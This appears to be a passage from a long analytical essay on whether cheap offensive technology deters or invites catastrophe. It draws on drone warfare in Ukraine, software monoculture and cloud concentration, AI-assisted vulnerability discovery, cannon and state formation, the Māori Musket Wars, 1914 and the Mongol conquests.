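Cheap drones may deter invasion by denial. An invading army has to move in the open while its opponent can wait under cover, so a weapon that makes striking easy may make conquest harder. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* suggests that autonomous weapons for defense should cost less than those for attack, because they don't have to travel and can be designed for ground the defender knows. But governments that can send machines instead of soldiers may start wars more readily.

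Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a defense research group in London, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged and destroyed in the war in Ukraine. But they also reported that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's explosive drones, which pilots steer by video link, never reached their targets. The drones cost about $500 each, so Ukraine can afford to lose most of them. If one in four arrives and it takes five hits to disable a tank, the defender uses 20 drones, or $10,000 worth, to disable a vehicle worth millions.

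Russia took only about 4,000 square kilometers in 2024, less than 1% of Ukraine, and by British and Ukrainian estimates more than 400,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded. Drones slowed its advance, but so did mines and artillery. Drones don't always favor the defender. In August 2024 Ukraine jammed Russian drones, crossed into Russia's Kursk region and quickly seized hundreds of square kilometers. Russian drones later attacked Ukraine's supply road there, and by the following spring Ukraine had lost almost all of that ground.

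The evidence for denial is clearer at sea. Ukraine had almost no navy left, yet its missiles and sea drones drove Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. That made a landing near Odesa much less likely and helped grain ships sail again. American commanders hope thousands of drones could similarly slow a Chinese invasion across the Taiwan Strait.

But none of this deterred Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. Most of these drones came later, and Russian leaders expected to win within days. Denial prevents a war only if the aggressor expects it. Otherwise the result may be a long war that neither side can win, which is better than conquest for the country under attack but still terrible for its people.

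Long-range drones let an attacker who only wants to destroy things do so without crossing the battlefield. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys at Ukrainian targets. Such a drone costs perhaps $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, so Ukraine has turned to guns, jamming and interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. United Nations monitors counted about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, with long-range weapons among the main causes.

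Cheap drones can also threaten the forces that nuclear deterrence depends on. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine released 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some thousands of kilometers from the front, and hit nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought about ten were destroyed. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and did not respond with nuclear weapons. A country that kept its few dozen warheads at one or two bases could lose most of its deterrent in a raid like that.

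## Does cheap attack discourage fragile centralization?

Fragile centralization is an arrangement in which one successful attack causes a large share of the possible loss. Examples include a country that keeps its whole nuclear arsenal at two air bases and a company that keeps all its customers' records in one database. If almost anyone could attack such targets cheaply, their owners might spread out what they have, and people would be less likely to lose a great deal at once.

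Fragile centralization can be technical or political. In the technical form, many people depend on one data store, one supplier or the same software. In the political form, they depend on one ruler or bloc, and whoever captures or misuses that position can harm everybody. Evidence about one form may not apply to the other, because a bank can split up its database and still control it, while few rulers willingly divide their own power.

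Cheap attack helps in either form only if concentrated value attracts attackers, owners respond by dispersing it, and the dispersal lowers total harm.

### Networks without a center

During the Cold War, American commanders needed a way to communicate after a nuclear attack. In a centralized network, every message passes through one hub, so one bomb on the hub can cut off everyone. In *On Distributed Communications*, RAND Corporation engineer Baran (1964) proposed a mesh instead, in which each station connects to several neighbors and can route messages around damage. He simulated attacks on a network of 324 stations and counted the surviving stations that could still reach each other.

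The mesh needed only about three times as many links as the bare minimum to survive very heavy attacks. When an attack destroyed half the stations, nearly all the rest stayed in contact. The links could be cheap, because the network worked almost as well even if each one was down half the time. An enemy whose weapons each had an even chance of hitting would need 288 of them to be reasonably sure of cutting a mesh in two along a line that 32 links cross.

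Dispersal can work well against an attacker who pays separately for each target, but it protects less as attacks get cheaper. Baran found that a mesh network holds up until the attack reaches a certain strength and then fails quickly, and cheaper weapons make that strength easier to reach.

Paul Baran's work is weaker evidence that owners respond to danger by dispersing their systems. The Air Force never built the network he proposed. Engineers later used his idea of sending messages in small blocks to build what became the internet, but they mainly wanted to share expensive computers.

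### The same flaw everywhere

Dispersal fails if one weapon can reach every station. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the world's computers were vulnerable in this way because nearly all of them ran Microsoft's software, which it called a monoculture. By one estimate, Windows made up 94% of the operating systems that American consumers bought in 2002. This uniformity helped the Nimda and Slammer worms spread, because the next machine they reached was very likely to run Microsoft's software too. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but a spare with the same flaw fails in the same attack.

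(The trade association that published the report represented several of Microsoft's competitors.)

A small risk to each computer can add up to a large risk of losing them all. Geer's *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005) describes a hypothetical company with 5,000 computers, where an infection on any one spreads to the rest. If each user has a 1 in 7,200 chance of catching it, the company has an even chance of losing all 5,000.

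Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, later qualified its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He pointed out that the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, updates and settings. He also thought the report had played down the drawbacks of diversity, since experts who concentrate on one system can secure it far better than less skilled staff can secure two.

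Adding a second system may increase the risk. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10% chance of a break-in. If either one gives access to all of a company's records, running both raises the chance of losing everything from 10% to 19%. If each holds half the records, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%. The benefit comes from separating the records, and using different software on each system only stops one attack from opening both halves.

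A cheaper way to get diversity is to vary copies of the same software automatically. Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture is a sensible defense if computers do this. Operating systems already place the parts of a program at random positions in memory, so an exploit that takes over one machine may only crash the next. This randomization doesn't protect against mistakes in a program's logic, such as the one that let attackers skip Rocket.Chat's authentication.

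### Splitting one store into a thousand

Before AI, many small targets were safe because attacking them was unprofitable. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley used this to explain why so few careless internet users came to harm. An attack that takes effort for each victim is worthwhile only if the victims are unusually valuable and easy to spot, and most people are neither.

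Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the attacker's calculation in one line:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Suppose a company can keep data worth 1,000,000 in one store or split it into 1,000 stores worth 1,000 each. For simplicity, every attack succeeds and the attacker gains whatever the company loses. The table shows the attacker's total profit. In the last row, all the stores share a flaw, so the attacker builds one exploit at the price shown and then pays 1 to use it on each store.

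| Arrangement | Attack costs 5,000 | Attack costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One store | 995,000 | 999,990 |
| 1,000 stores with different flaws | Nothing worth attacking | 990,000 |
| 1,000 stores with the same flaw | 994,000 | 998,990 |

When an attack costs 5,000, splitting the data protects all of it, because the attacker would lose 4,000 on each attack. When an attack costs 10, splitting reduces the attacker's profit by only about 1%. To make attacks unprofitable again, the company would need to split the data across more than 100,000 stores, compared with just over 200 when an attack costs 5,000. If the stores share a flaw, splitting gives almost no protection at either price.

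AI has already made attacks on obscure software cheaper. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It found three high-severity and 16 medium-severity flaws for $270. One extension took instructions from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone could have bought the address and attacked the extension's users. The researchers warned the developers, but only one replied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not turn the flaws into exploits, but newer models build exploits for much harder targets.

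AI can also make a small store of data more valuable to a thief. Another Claude model searched the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and found that one of them was having an affair with a coworker. A blackmailer could use such a secret, but reading every victim's email by hand to find one would rarely have been worth the time.

Dispersal still limits what any one attack can do, provided the stores don't share a flaw. Suppose each store faces one attack with a 10% chance of success. If everything is in one store, there is a 10% chance of losing it all. If it is split evenly among a thousand separate stores, about 100 of them would be lost, and almost never more than 130. The average loss is the same, so dispersal helps here only if losing everything at once is worse than losing the same amount piece by piece. It often is. For example, when one hospital's computers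 fail, ambulances can go to the next hospital, unless that one has failed too.

### Why small owners move to large providers

Owners can also respond to cheap attack by guarding one store better. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an attacker who has to get through n independent layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is

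L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

If an attack costs 10 instead of 5,000, the same budget pays for 500 times as many attempts. If each layer of defense stops half of the attempts that reach it, nine more layers are enough to make up the difference, because nine halvings divide the chance that an attempt gets through by 512.

If a layer costs 500, nine layers cost 4,500, which is less than half a percent of the value of what the single store holds. Each small store would also need nine layers, which would cost more than four times the value of what it has to protect. Cheap attack therefore gives small owners a strong reason to move their data into somebody else's large store instead of keeping it dispersed.

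The layers have to be independent for this to work, just as the small stores do. Lohn also considers attackers who learn. If every layer stops the first attempt and fails from then on, ten layers fall within 20 attempts, so somebody has to notice the attack before then. Unlike a small clinic, a large provider can pay people to watch its systems all night.

A software monoculture makes a single flaw more dangerous, but it may also make it cheaper for defenders to use AI to find that flaw first. Withers (2025) warns in *Tipping the Scales* that the best models may become too expensive for defenders to run on everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to aim them at one part. Organizations that use the same software can share that expense. If a thorough search of a program costs $20,000, a thousand organizations that all use it can pay $20 each instead of the $20,000 each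 would pay if they all used different programs.

Many small organizations lack basic security measures. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Some of the firms without these measures may have judged, reasonably at the time, that nobody would bother to attack them.

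Large organizations have also had first access to new defenses. Project Glasswing was open only to invited organizations, and the biggest web hosts got the October 2026 PHP patches first. A small business that rented space from one of those hosts was probably safer that week than one that ran its own server.

Organizations have shown little interest in diversifying their software. By 2005, two years after the monoculture report, Geer saw no rush to diversify. Members of Congress had pressed the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer about the danger at a hearing, but the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktop computers, all running Microsoft's software. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, businesses were betting that diversity would cost more than it was worth. In 2020, even Microsoft replaced its own browser engine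 in Edge with Google's.

However, large data stores do not always get the protection their owners could afford. In 2017 attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. According to Murphy and Stone, an internal audit had found eight serious problems with how the company installed patches, and the company had failed to carry out the audit's recommendations. The attackers got in through a flaw that had been public for two months, and Equifax took 76 days to notice them.

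### When a large provider fails

Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a combined share of a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. That October, a fault in the software that manages network addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted its Virginia data centers for most of a day, and messaging apps, games and British banks stopped working. A month later, an oversized configuration file at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, took X and ChatGPT offline for several hours.

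Both were accidents, so they show how much depends on one provider but not how easily an attacker could bring it down. They also show that a provider can disperse its buildings without dispersing its software. Amazon spreads each region across separate groups of data centers so that a fire or a bomb cannot stop them all. After drones hit sites in the Gulf in 2026, customers of those sites could often use computers elsewhere. But in Virginia, all the buildings relied on the same faulty address system.

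In February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to break into Change Healthcare, which handled medical payments for much of the United States. They got in through a remote login that lacked multi-factor authentication. Hospitals and pharmacies could not bill insurers for weeks, and the criminals took data on about 190 million people. Using a stolen password is among the cheapest ways to attack, but the damage was enormous because so many hospitals and pharmacies depended on one company.

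*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) argues that as markets concentrate, cyber risk moves toward the largest hubs and the risk to the whole system grows. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* blames monoculture for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but many of them did critical work.

Whether moving to a large provider makes people safer depends on how much more harm failures do when they happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 10% chance of a break-in each year, while a shared provider has a 1% chance of one that stops them all. Moving to the shared provider cuts the average number of clinics hit from 100 a year to 10. But if a failure harms each clinic's patients more than ten times as much when every other clinic is also down, the move increases expected harm.

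Providers can reduce that danger without giving up their expertise. They can encrypt each customer's data with a different key, and update machines in small groups so that a bad update stops only a few. These measures cost money, and a provider has reason to spend too little on them because its customers bear most of the loss.

### Cheap weapons and the weak

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that ages of expensive weapons tend to be ages of despotism, while cheap and simple weapons give ordinary people a chance. Tanks and bombers strengthened whoever owned the factories. People could make muskets almost anywhere, and Orwell credited these weapons with the success of the American and French revolutions. Later, smuggled rifles let the Boers and even Tibetans fight for their independence, sometimes successfully.

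This matters for safety as well as freedom, because governments that nobody could stop killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century. But Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also thought that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, it might have ended the centralized police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

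AI fits his rule only partly. Training a strong model takes enormous data centers, which favors the powerful, but once a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them. A rebel group with an open-weight model might break into a ministry's computers, but it could not hold a province that way, as people with rifles could. Defenders can also respond to hacking with patches, extra layers of security and constant monitoring, and the strong can afford more of these. Governments may also respond by tightening control. Nick Bostrom's case for global surveillance starts from the fear that almost anyone might become able to cause mass destruction.

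### Siege cannon and larger states

New weapons have made old defenses useless in Europe before. Medieval cities had tall, thin walls that besieging armies seldom got through, but cannon changed that over about 75 years. Around 1525, Italian engineers settled on a low, thick wall whose angled corners let defenders fire on anyone approaching, but it was extremely expensive.

Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that the cost of the new walls pushed small cities into large states. In 1553 Siena built such walls to hold off Florence, but this left too little money to pay enough soldiers to defend them, and the city surrendered. A large state could fortify only its border. In a ten-by-ten grid of 100 cities, for example, only 36 are on the edge. An alliance could in principle save money the same way, but its interior cities had a strong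 incentive to let the border cities pay. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, won territory from Denmark in the fourteenth century and later gave it up because no member would pay to guard it.

Their data on more than 6,000 European cities fit this account. Walls that could resist cannon were more common near borders, while older walls had been spread more evenly. Limestone made building cheaper, and cities near it had been more likely to build the older walls. They were no more likely to build the new kind, which is what we would expect if states were now choosing the sites and helping to pay. But this doesn't prove that cannon made the states larger, because a state that had grown for some other reason would also put its best walls on its borders.

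Scott Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), disputes the idea that changes in warfare produced large states. Using data on every European state from 1100 to 1790, he found that the typical state stayed small long after cannon arrived, and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Rich cities could hire soldiers and buy guns, and in the fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60% greater than France's. He thinks trade and the growth of towns explain Europe's political map better than war does.

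Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, in *War Did Make States* (2023), combined Abramson's border data with records of conflicts and reached a different conclusion. They found little sign that conquest drastically reduced the number of small states, but strong evidence that war helped the great powers expand from 1490 onward. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *State Capacity* (2015), studied 374 battles and suggest that as money became more important for winning wars, internally united states raised more of it and divided ones fell behind.

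These findings are compatible, because the typical state can stay small while a few large ones take up more of the map. Mangini and Petroff accept that cities rich enough to pay for their own walls could stay independent. The size of the largest powers matters more for judging fragile centralization than the size of the typical state, so the evidence leans toward cannon having increased it.

Cannon were expensive and complex, so Orwell might have expected this result. But small organizations now face much the same problem as Siena did. Their old defenses no longer work and they can't afford new ones, while a large cloud provider offers roughly the protection that a large state did then.

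### Dispersal or conquest

The case for dispersal also conflicts with another argument for cheap offense. In the model of two armed states, a strong advantage for attackers can raise total welfare because a quick war leaves one winner, which no longer has to pay for arms. But having one winner is the political form of fragile centralization, so cheap attack cannot both keep power dispersed and produce the savings that follow conquest.

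The conflict matters because conquest raised total welfare only slightly in the worked example, from 4.4 to 4.5. If we count the danger of having a single ruler as a loss of more than about 0.1, that gain disappears.

Each argument can be right in different cases. Conquest is more likely when only a few states can attack easily and they can hold what they take. If many people can attack but none of them can govern what they break into, no conqueror emerges, and power may stay dispersed. The threat to sabotage any superintelligence project belongs with the dispersal argument, because it is meant to stop one state from dominating the rest. It is inconsistent to welcome that threat for preventing a single winner and also welcome easy conquest in the same rivalry for producing one.

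## Historical cases in which easy attack was catastrophic

In the early nineteenth century, perhaps 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand in many independent tribes, none of which could rule the others. European traders then began selling them muskets, and roughly 20,000 people died in the wars of the next three decades.

The Musket Wars are a fairly direct test of whether easy attack eventually leads to a safer balance, because muskets reached almost everyone and the fighting stopped. In the Mongol conquests, by contrast, one attacker kept its advantage for two generations. In 1914, attackers had no such advantage, though many generals thought they did.

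### Muskets and potatoes

The first muskets in New Zealand were little use. In 1807 about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, took a few muskets to war against their neighbors Ngāti Whātua. RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a history by the country's public broadcaster, describes how the Ngāti Whātua leader had his men drop to the ground as Ngāpuhi raised their guns. His men then charged before Ngāpuhi could reload, and won.

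One of the survivors, Hongi Hika, decided that Ngāpuhi needed far more guns. The tribe had a near monopoly on the trade because it lived around the Bay of Islands, the harbor European ships used most (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). In 1821 Hongi came home from a voyage to England and Sydney with 300 muskets, according to NZHistory. The next year about 3,000 of his warriors attacked Mātakitaki, a group of fortified settlements (pā) where some 5,000 people had taken shelter. The gunfire started a panic, and a bridge over a deep ditch collapsed under the people trying to escape. As many as 1,500 died, many of them trampled or smothered.

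Much of the attackers' advantage came from fear. The guns were still unreliable, but people who had never faced them had heard terrible stories about them, and NZHistory attributes many of Ngāpuhi's victories to panic.

Some historians think potatoes mattered at least as much as muskets. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, which kept warriors at home for much of the year. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also produced more food per hectare and kept well on long journeys. Māori also traded potatoes for muskets. The price of a musket reached 200 baskets of potatoes or 15 pigs before settling at 120 baskets or 10 pigs by 1827, according to *Valuable introductions* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia.

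Captives grew much of this food, so a successful raid brought in more workers, who grew more potatoes to trade for guns for the next raid. Attacking therefore became easier most quickly for groups that had already done it successfully.

### Arming the rivals

Tribes within reach of Ngāpuhi had to buy guns or flee. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) cites an estimate from a British ship that Ngāpuhi had 500 muskets in 1820. By 1826, a missionary had counted thousands of muskets in the north. Sydney's shipping records show that more than 18,000 muskets left for New Zealand during the 1830s. If each cost 120 baskets of potatoes, Māori paid over 2 million baskets for them, a large expense for a small population.

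Defenders also redesigned their fortifications. Keane's *Musket wars* describes the new "gunfighter pā", in which a light outer fence stalled a charging enemy at close range while defenders fired from a trench behind a second fence. Later builders added angles that let defenders shoot along the wall, much as Italian engineers had done three centuries earlier. They also used bundles of green flax to absorb the enemy's shot.

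These measures worked. Hongi took 3,000 warriors to Rotorua in 1823 but only 350 on his campaign two years later, partly because a society of farmers and fishermen couldn't keep so many men at war. In 1832 the Waikato tribes, who had lost badly at Mātakitaki ten years earlier, drove off a Ngāpuhi invasion.

But muskets bought for protection were just as useful for attack, and attacks kept spreading to people who had not yet armed. By 1826 Waikato was invading Taranaki, on the west coast. Some Taranaki groups moved south and joined Ngāti Toa, a tribe that Waikato had already expelled from its own land. Ngāti Toa went on to attack the South Island.

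In November 1835, two groups from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship at the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometers east of New Zealand. The islands' people, the Moriori, had an old law against killing, and their council decided to keep it. The invaders killed between a fifth and a sixth of them and enslaved the rest, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*. After years of slavery and imported disease, only 101 Moriori were left in 1862.

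### How many people died?

Keane puts the total at around 20,000 deaths, direct and indirect. That is more than the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War, when the country had over ten times as many people. In Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*, the demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai estimate that 4,000 Māori died each year from all causes between 1810 and 1840, perhaps 700 of them because of war. Over thirty years that makes a similar total of 21,000 war deaths, which is less than a fifth of all deaths and far fewer than disease caused.

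Older writers claimed that 60,000 to 80,000 people died because of fighting between 1820 and 1840. New Zealand Books' *Taua*, a review of a book by the historian Angela Ballara, explains why she rejected such numbers. Early writers had inflated 300 to 500 deaths in a battle at Kaiapoi to more than 1,400, and 60 deaths in a battle in Hauraki to 1,000. Observers also took empty land as a sign that its people were dead, when many were sheltering elsewhere and later came back.

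The older totals are also hard to fit with a population of about 100,000 at the start and 70,000 to 90,000 in 1840. But according to a 2019 essay in the NZ Herald, the starting figure is itself a guess, and the true number may have been 200,000 or more. The essay cites estimates of 300 to 2,000 war deaths a year and finds no coherent method behind any of them. Over thirty years, those rates would mean 9,000 to 60,000 deaths.

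Nobody knows how many of these people would have died in wars without muskets. Ballara argues that Māori tribes had always fought over offenses and old defeats, and that most of these wars would have happened anyway, though with fewer deaths. Her reviewer, Rawiri Taonui, thinks she underrates what muskets could do when only one side had them. Tribes that had seen muskets in battle still gave up enormous amounts of food to get them, which supports his view.

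### Why the Musket Wars stopped

The historian James Belich gives the simplest explanation, that the wars "stopped when and because everyone had them", meaning muskets and potatoes. Once every target could shoot back from behind a redesigned wall, attackers could no longer expect an easy victory. Keane adds an economic reason. Once a tribe had all the guns it needed, it could stop growing food to pay for more, so the burden of arming was temporary.

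Other explanations for the end of the wars don't depend on weapons. NZHistory's *End of the wars* emphasizes weariness and tribal economies that could not support more fighting. Hongi, who could raise an army as few others could, died of a wound in 1828. Some Māori became Christians and refused to take revenge, and missionaries gave rivals a way to make peace without losing face. Matthew Wright, whose book is reviewed in New Zealand Books' *Guns and Utu*, thinks exhaustion mattered more than conversion. British officials also stepped in at times, and in 1845 they helped talk two sides out of what would have been the last battle.

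These changes came at about the same time, so they are hard to separate. The invasion of the Chathams is some evidence for Belich's view. In 1835, when war between well-armed tribes was already dying down, two groups that had been through years of fighting still had the energy to cross 800 kilometers of ocean and attack people who would not fight back.

Peace sometimes came before arms were equal, though. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking women, and Hongi's niece married the brother of the Waikato leader Te Wherowhero. This ended the quarrel between the two leaders' kin groups while Ngāpuhi still had far more guns, although other parts of the two tribes soon fought again. If equal arms were necessary for peace, a faster and more even spread of muskets might have saved many lives, because the worst defeats came when only one side had them. But nobody controlled the trade,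 and when the missionaries Hongi protected refused to sell him guns, he bought them elsewhere.

The new balance between the tribes was brief. Britain decided to colonize New Zealand in 1840, partly because of unease about the traders' part in the wars. The fighting had also emptied large areas of land, and settlers bought some of it while its owners were away. Those purchases helped cause the next wars, between Māori and the British Crown.

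### The belief in attack before 1914

Before the First World War, new weapons mostly helped defenders. A few men with machine guns behind barbed wire could stop hundreds, and railways brought reinforcements to a threatened position faster than attackers could advance on foot. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that Europe's leaders came to believe that attackers had the advantage, and that this belief was a principal cause of the war.

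Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, calculated that better firearms must help the attack. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, their lead grows to 10,000.

He had not accounted for trenches. Suppose one bullet in 100 hits a man running across open ground, but only one in 1,000 hits a man under cover, and the attackers need five minutes to cross. If each man fires one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 50 men. If each fires ten, they lose nearly 500, a quarter of their force, while killing or wounding only about 100 defenders.

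German leaders also expected other countries to give way to a strong attacker. On August 3, 1914, the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, still hoped that Belgium would come to terms. The foreign secretary had predicted that Britain would stay neutral. Belgium fought, and Britain entered the war on August 4.

Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) traced these beliefs partly to the armies' own interests. A general who attacks can follow a prepared timetable instead of reacting to the enemy, and plans for a quick victory helped justify large professional forces.

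The generals had plenty of evidence against their view. The American Civil War, the Russo-Turkish War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown how well entrenched defenders could hold off an attack. Many officers knew about these wars but thought that better morale would get their own men through the defenders' fire. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914, most of them while attacking. Estimates of total deaths in the First World War usually run from 15 million to 22 million, though Van Evera, in *The Origins of the First World War*, gives nearly 26 million.

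Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, used newer archival evidence to challenge this account. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. On his reading, they had no grand plan for a quick victory, did not misunderstand modern weapons, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

Snyder published a reply in 2008, and the question is unlikely to be settled. Each consensus about the war's origins has been short-lived, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. Lieber's objection is about Germany, so French generals may still have believed what they wrote.

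If Van Evera is right, 1914 shows the danger of wrongly believing that attack is easy, and only indirectly the danger of easy attack itself. The indirect link is still worrying, because new weapons encouraged the belief even though they favored defenders. Van Evera later admitted he had no good answer for how to correct such illusions.

If Lieber is right, a government that knew defense was strong attacked anyway because it wanted the prize so much, which is a problem for anyone who relies on deterrence by denial. Neither account shows what would have happened if attack really had been easy.

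Europe was no safer after the First World War, since a larger war began in 1939, 21 years after the first ended. Leaders could easily have corrected their mistake, because in 1898 the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch had published a long study predicting that soldiers would dig in and that the war would become a stalemate.

### The Mongol conquests

Genghis Khan united the tribes of the Mongolian steppe in 1206. His armies had excellent mounted archers and strict organization, though no new weapon comparable to the musket. Each rider brought several horses, which lived mostly on grass, so the army could travel far with few supplies. Chinese and later Persian engineers built siege engines for the army, and captives did much of the dangerous work at the walls. As in New Zealand, the attackers gained people from each victory who made the next one easier.

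Trager and his co-authors list the Mongol invasions of the Middle East among their examples of the U-shaped welfare curve, in which a strong enough advantage for attackers makes wars short and less damaging. The Mongol invasions were often short. The Khwarazmian Empire, which ruled much of Iran and Central Asia, lost nearly all its great cities between 1219 and 1221. Baghdad surrendered in February 1258 after a siege of less than two weeks.

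But most of the killing came after the fighting. At Merv, in what is now Turkmenistan, the inhabitants surrendered, and the Mongols led them out of the city and killed them. The historian Juvayni put the dead there at 1.3 million, far more than the city could have held. Hulagu, a grandson of Genghis who conquered Baghdad, boasted in a letter to the king of France that his men had killed more than 200,000 people there.

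In the model, a quick war avoids the harm of further military operations. At Merv and Baghdad, military operations caused only a small part of the harm, and the conquests were quick partly because of massacres. Cities that submitted at once often escaped destruction, and many opened their gates after hearing what had happened to cities that resisted. Counting only the later, easy campaigns leaves out the earlier killings that helped make them easy.

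Some of the wars were long. The Jin dynasty in northern China held out for 23 years, and the Song in the south for more than four decades. The Jin counted over 7 million households in the north in 1207, while Mongol officials registered fewer than 2 million in the 1230s. The difference doesn't measure deaths, because many of the missing people had fled south or become dependents of Mongol nobles who kept them off the rolls. Estimates of the deaths from all the conquests commonly run from 20 million to more than 40 million, in a world of perhaps 400 million people, but no reliable count supports any of them.

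Defenders adapted slowly to the Mongols. In 1241 the Mongols destroyed Hungary's army and killed perhaps a quarter of the country's people, though estimates vary widely. King Béla IV then encouraged his nobles to build stone castles, and a large Mongol army failed when it returned in 1285. The Mamluks of Egypt beat a Mongol force in 1260, but many Mamluks were steppe horsemen who already fought in much the same way as the Mongols.

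The case that the Mongol conquests left the empire safer rests mainly on trade. By the late thirteenth century, merchants could travel from the Black Sea to China under Mongol protection. But the empire didn't stay united. After the ruler Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the throne, and by 1262 the Mongols of Iran were at war with the Mongols of the Russian steppe. In the two-state model, the winner never has to buy arms again, but the Mongols soon became each other's rivals.

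If the conquests killed 30 million people, even a real peace lasting a century would have had to save 300,000 lives every year to offset those deaths. That is about nine times the yearly battle deaths in Europe's great-power wars between 1648 and 1789, although those figures leave out civilians.

The trade routes may also have carried plague. Researchers have found plague DNA in graves from 1338 in what is now Kyrgyzstan, and within ten years the Black Death was in Europe, where it killed at least a third of the population. Historians disagree about how much Mongol rule contributed to its spread. Anyone who credits the empire with connecting Asia to Europe should probably also blame it for some of the plague.

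Trade also probably did not require conquest. Merchants had crossed Asia for centuries under many rulers, and Song China was among the richest societies in the world before the Mongols invaded.

### Where the favorable arguments failed

The Musket Wars come closest to supporting the argument that attacks make defenders invest. Māori made lasting improvements to their defenses within about ten years. But the argument assumes that defenses improve in time, and these improvements came after the worst defeats and never reached the Moriori. WannaCry's victims also lacked a defense that already existed when they were attacked. The threat of retaliation didn't prevent the early raids either. Victims wanted revenge but couldn't take it until they had guns, and some then attacked groups that had nothing to do with the original raids.

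In 1914 the arguments failed at an earlier step. Visible attacks can improve safety only if people learn the right lesson from them, and Europe's armies had not done so despite watching half a century of wars. A strong defense deters only those who recognize it and who prefer peace to the losses victory would require.

The Mongol conquests are the strongest evidence against the idea that decisive wars do little harm. They also cast doubt on Fearon's suggestion that rulers become careful when they could lose everything in a war. In 1218 a Khwarazmian governor killed a caravan of merchants under Mongol protection, and when Genghis sent envoys to demand justice, the shah had one of them executed. The shah died a fugitive two years later. He may not have known how strong the Mongols were, but in that case Fearon's suggestion applies only when rulers know their enemies' strength.

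The argument from depletion could not realistically have applied in any of these cases, because a new wall protects only one village, while a patch can remove a software flaw from every copy of a program.

These three cases were chosen because they ended in catastrophe, so they can't be used to estimate how often easy attack ends that way. If attack had become much easier a hundred times in history, these three would look the same whether the other 97 had gone well or badly. The case of 1914 is also a weak test because it inspired much of the theory about the dangers of offense. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against using a case to test a theory it helped create. A fairer test would begin with a list of inventions that made attack easier, drawn up by someone who did not yet know what followed each one.

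## Harms that cannot be repaired afterwards

Māori built better fortifications after their worst defeats, and Hungary built stone castles after the Mongols left. In both places, enough people survived the first attacks to act on what they had learned. Most arguments that cheap offense can make the world safer assume that victims will again survive to respond. But a company can't spend more on security after an attack that puts it out of business, and a government can't retaliate after one that destroys it.

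This assumption is safe for most attacks on software, even though some of the damage is permanent. Nobody can take back a stolen medical record. In June 2024, ransomware crippled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and a long wait for a test result contributed to a patient's death. But the hospitals recovered, and others could learn from the attack.

The Course Correct points out that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing what goes wrong. That is a terrible plan if an early failure could kill millions. The safer years that were supposed to make up for a bad transition might never come.

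### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that building one had instead required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

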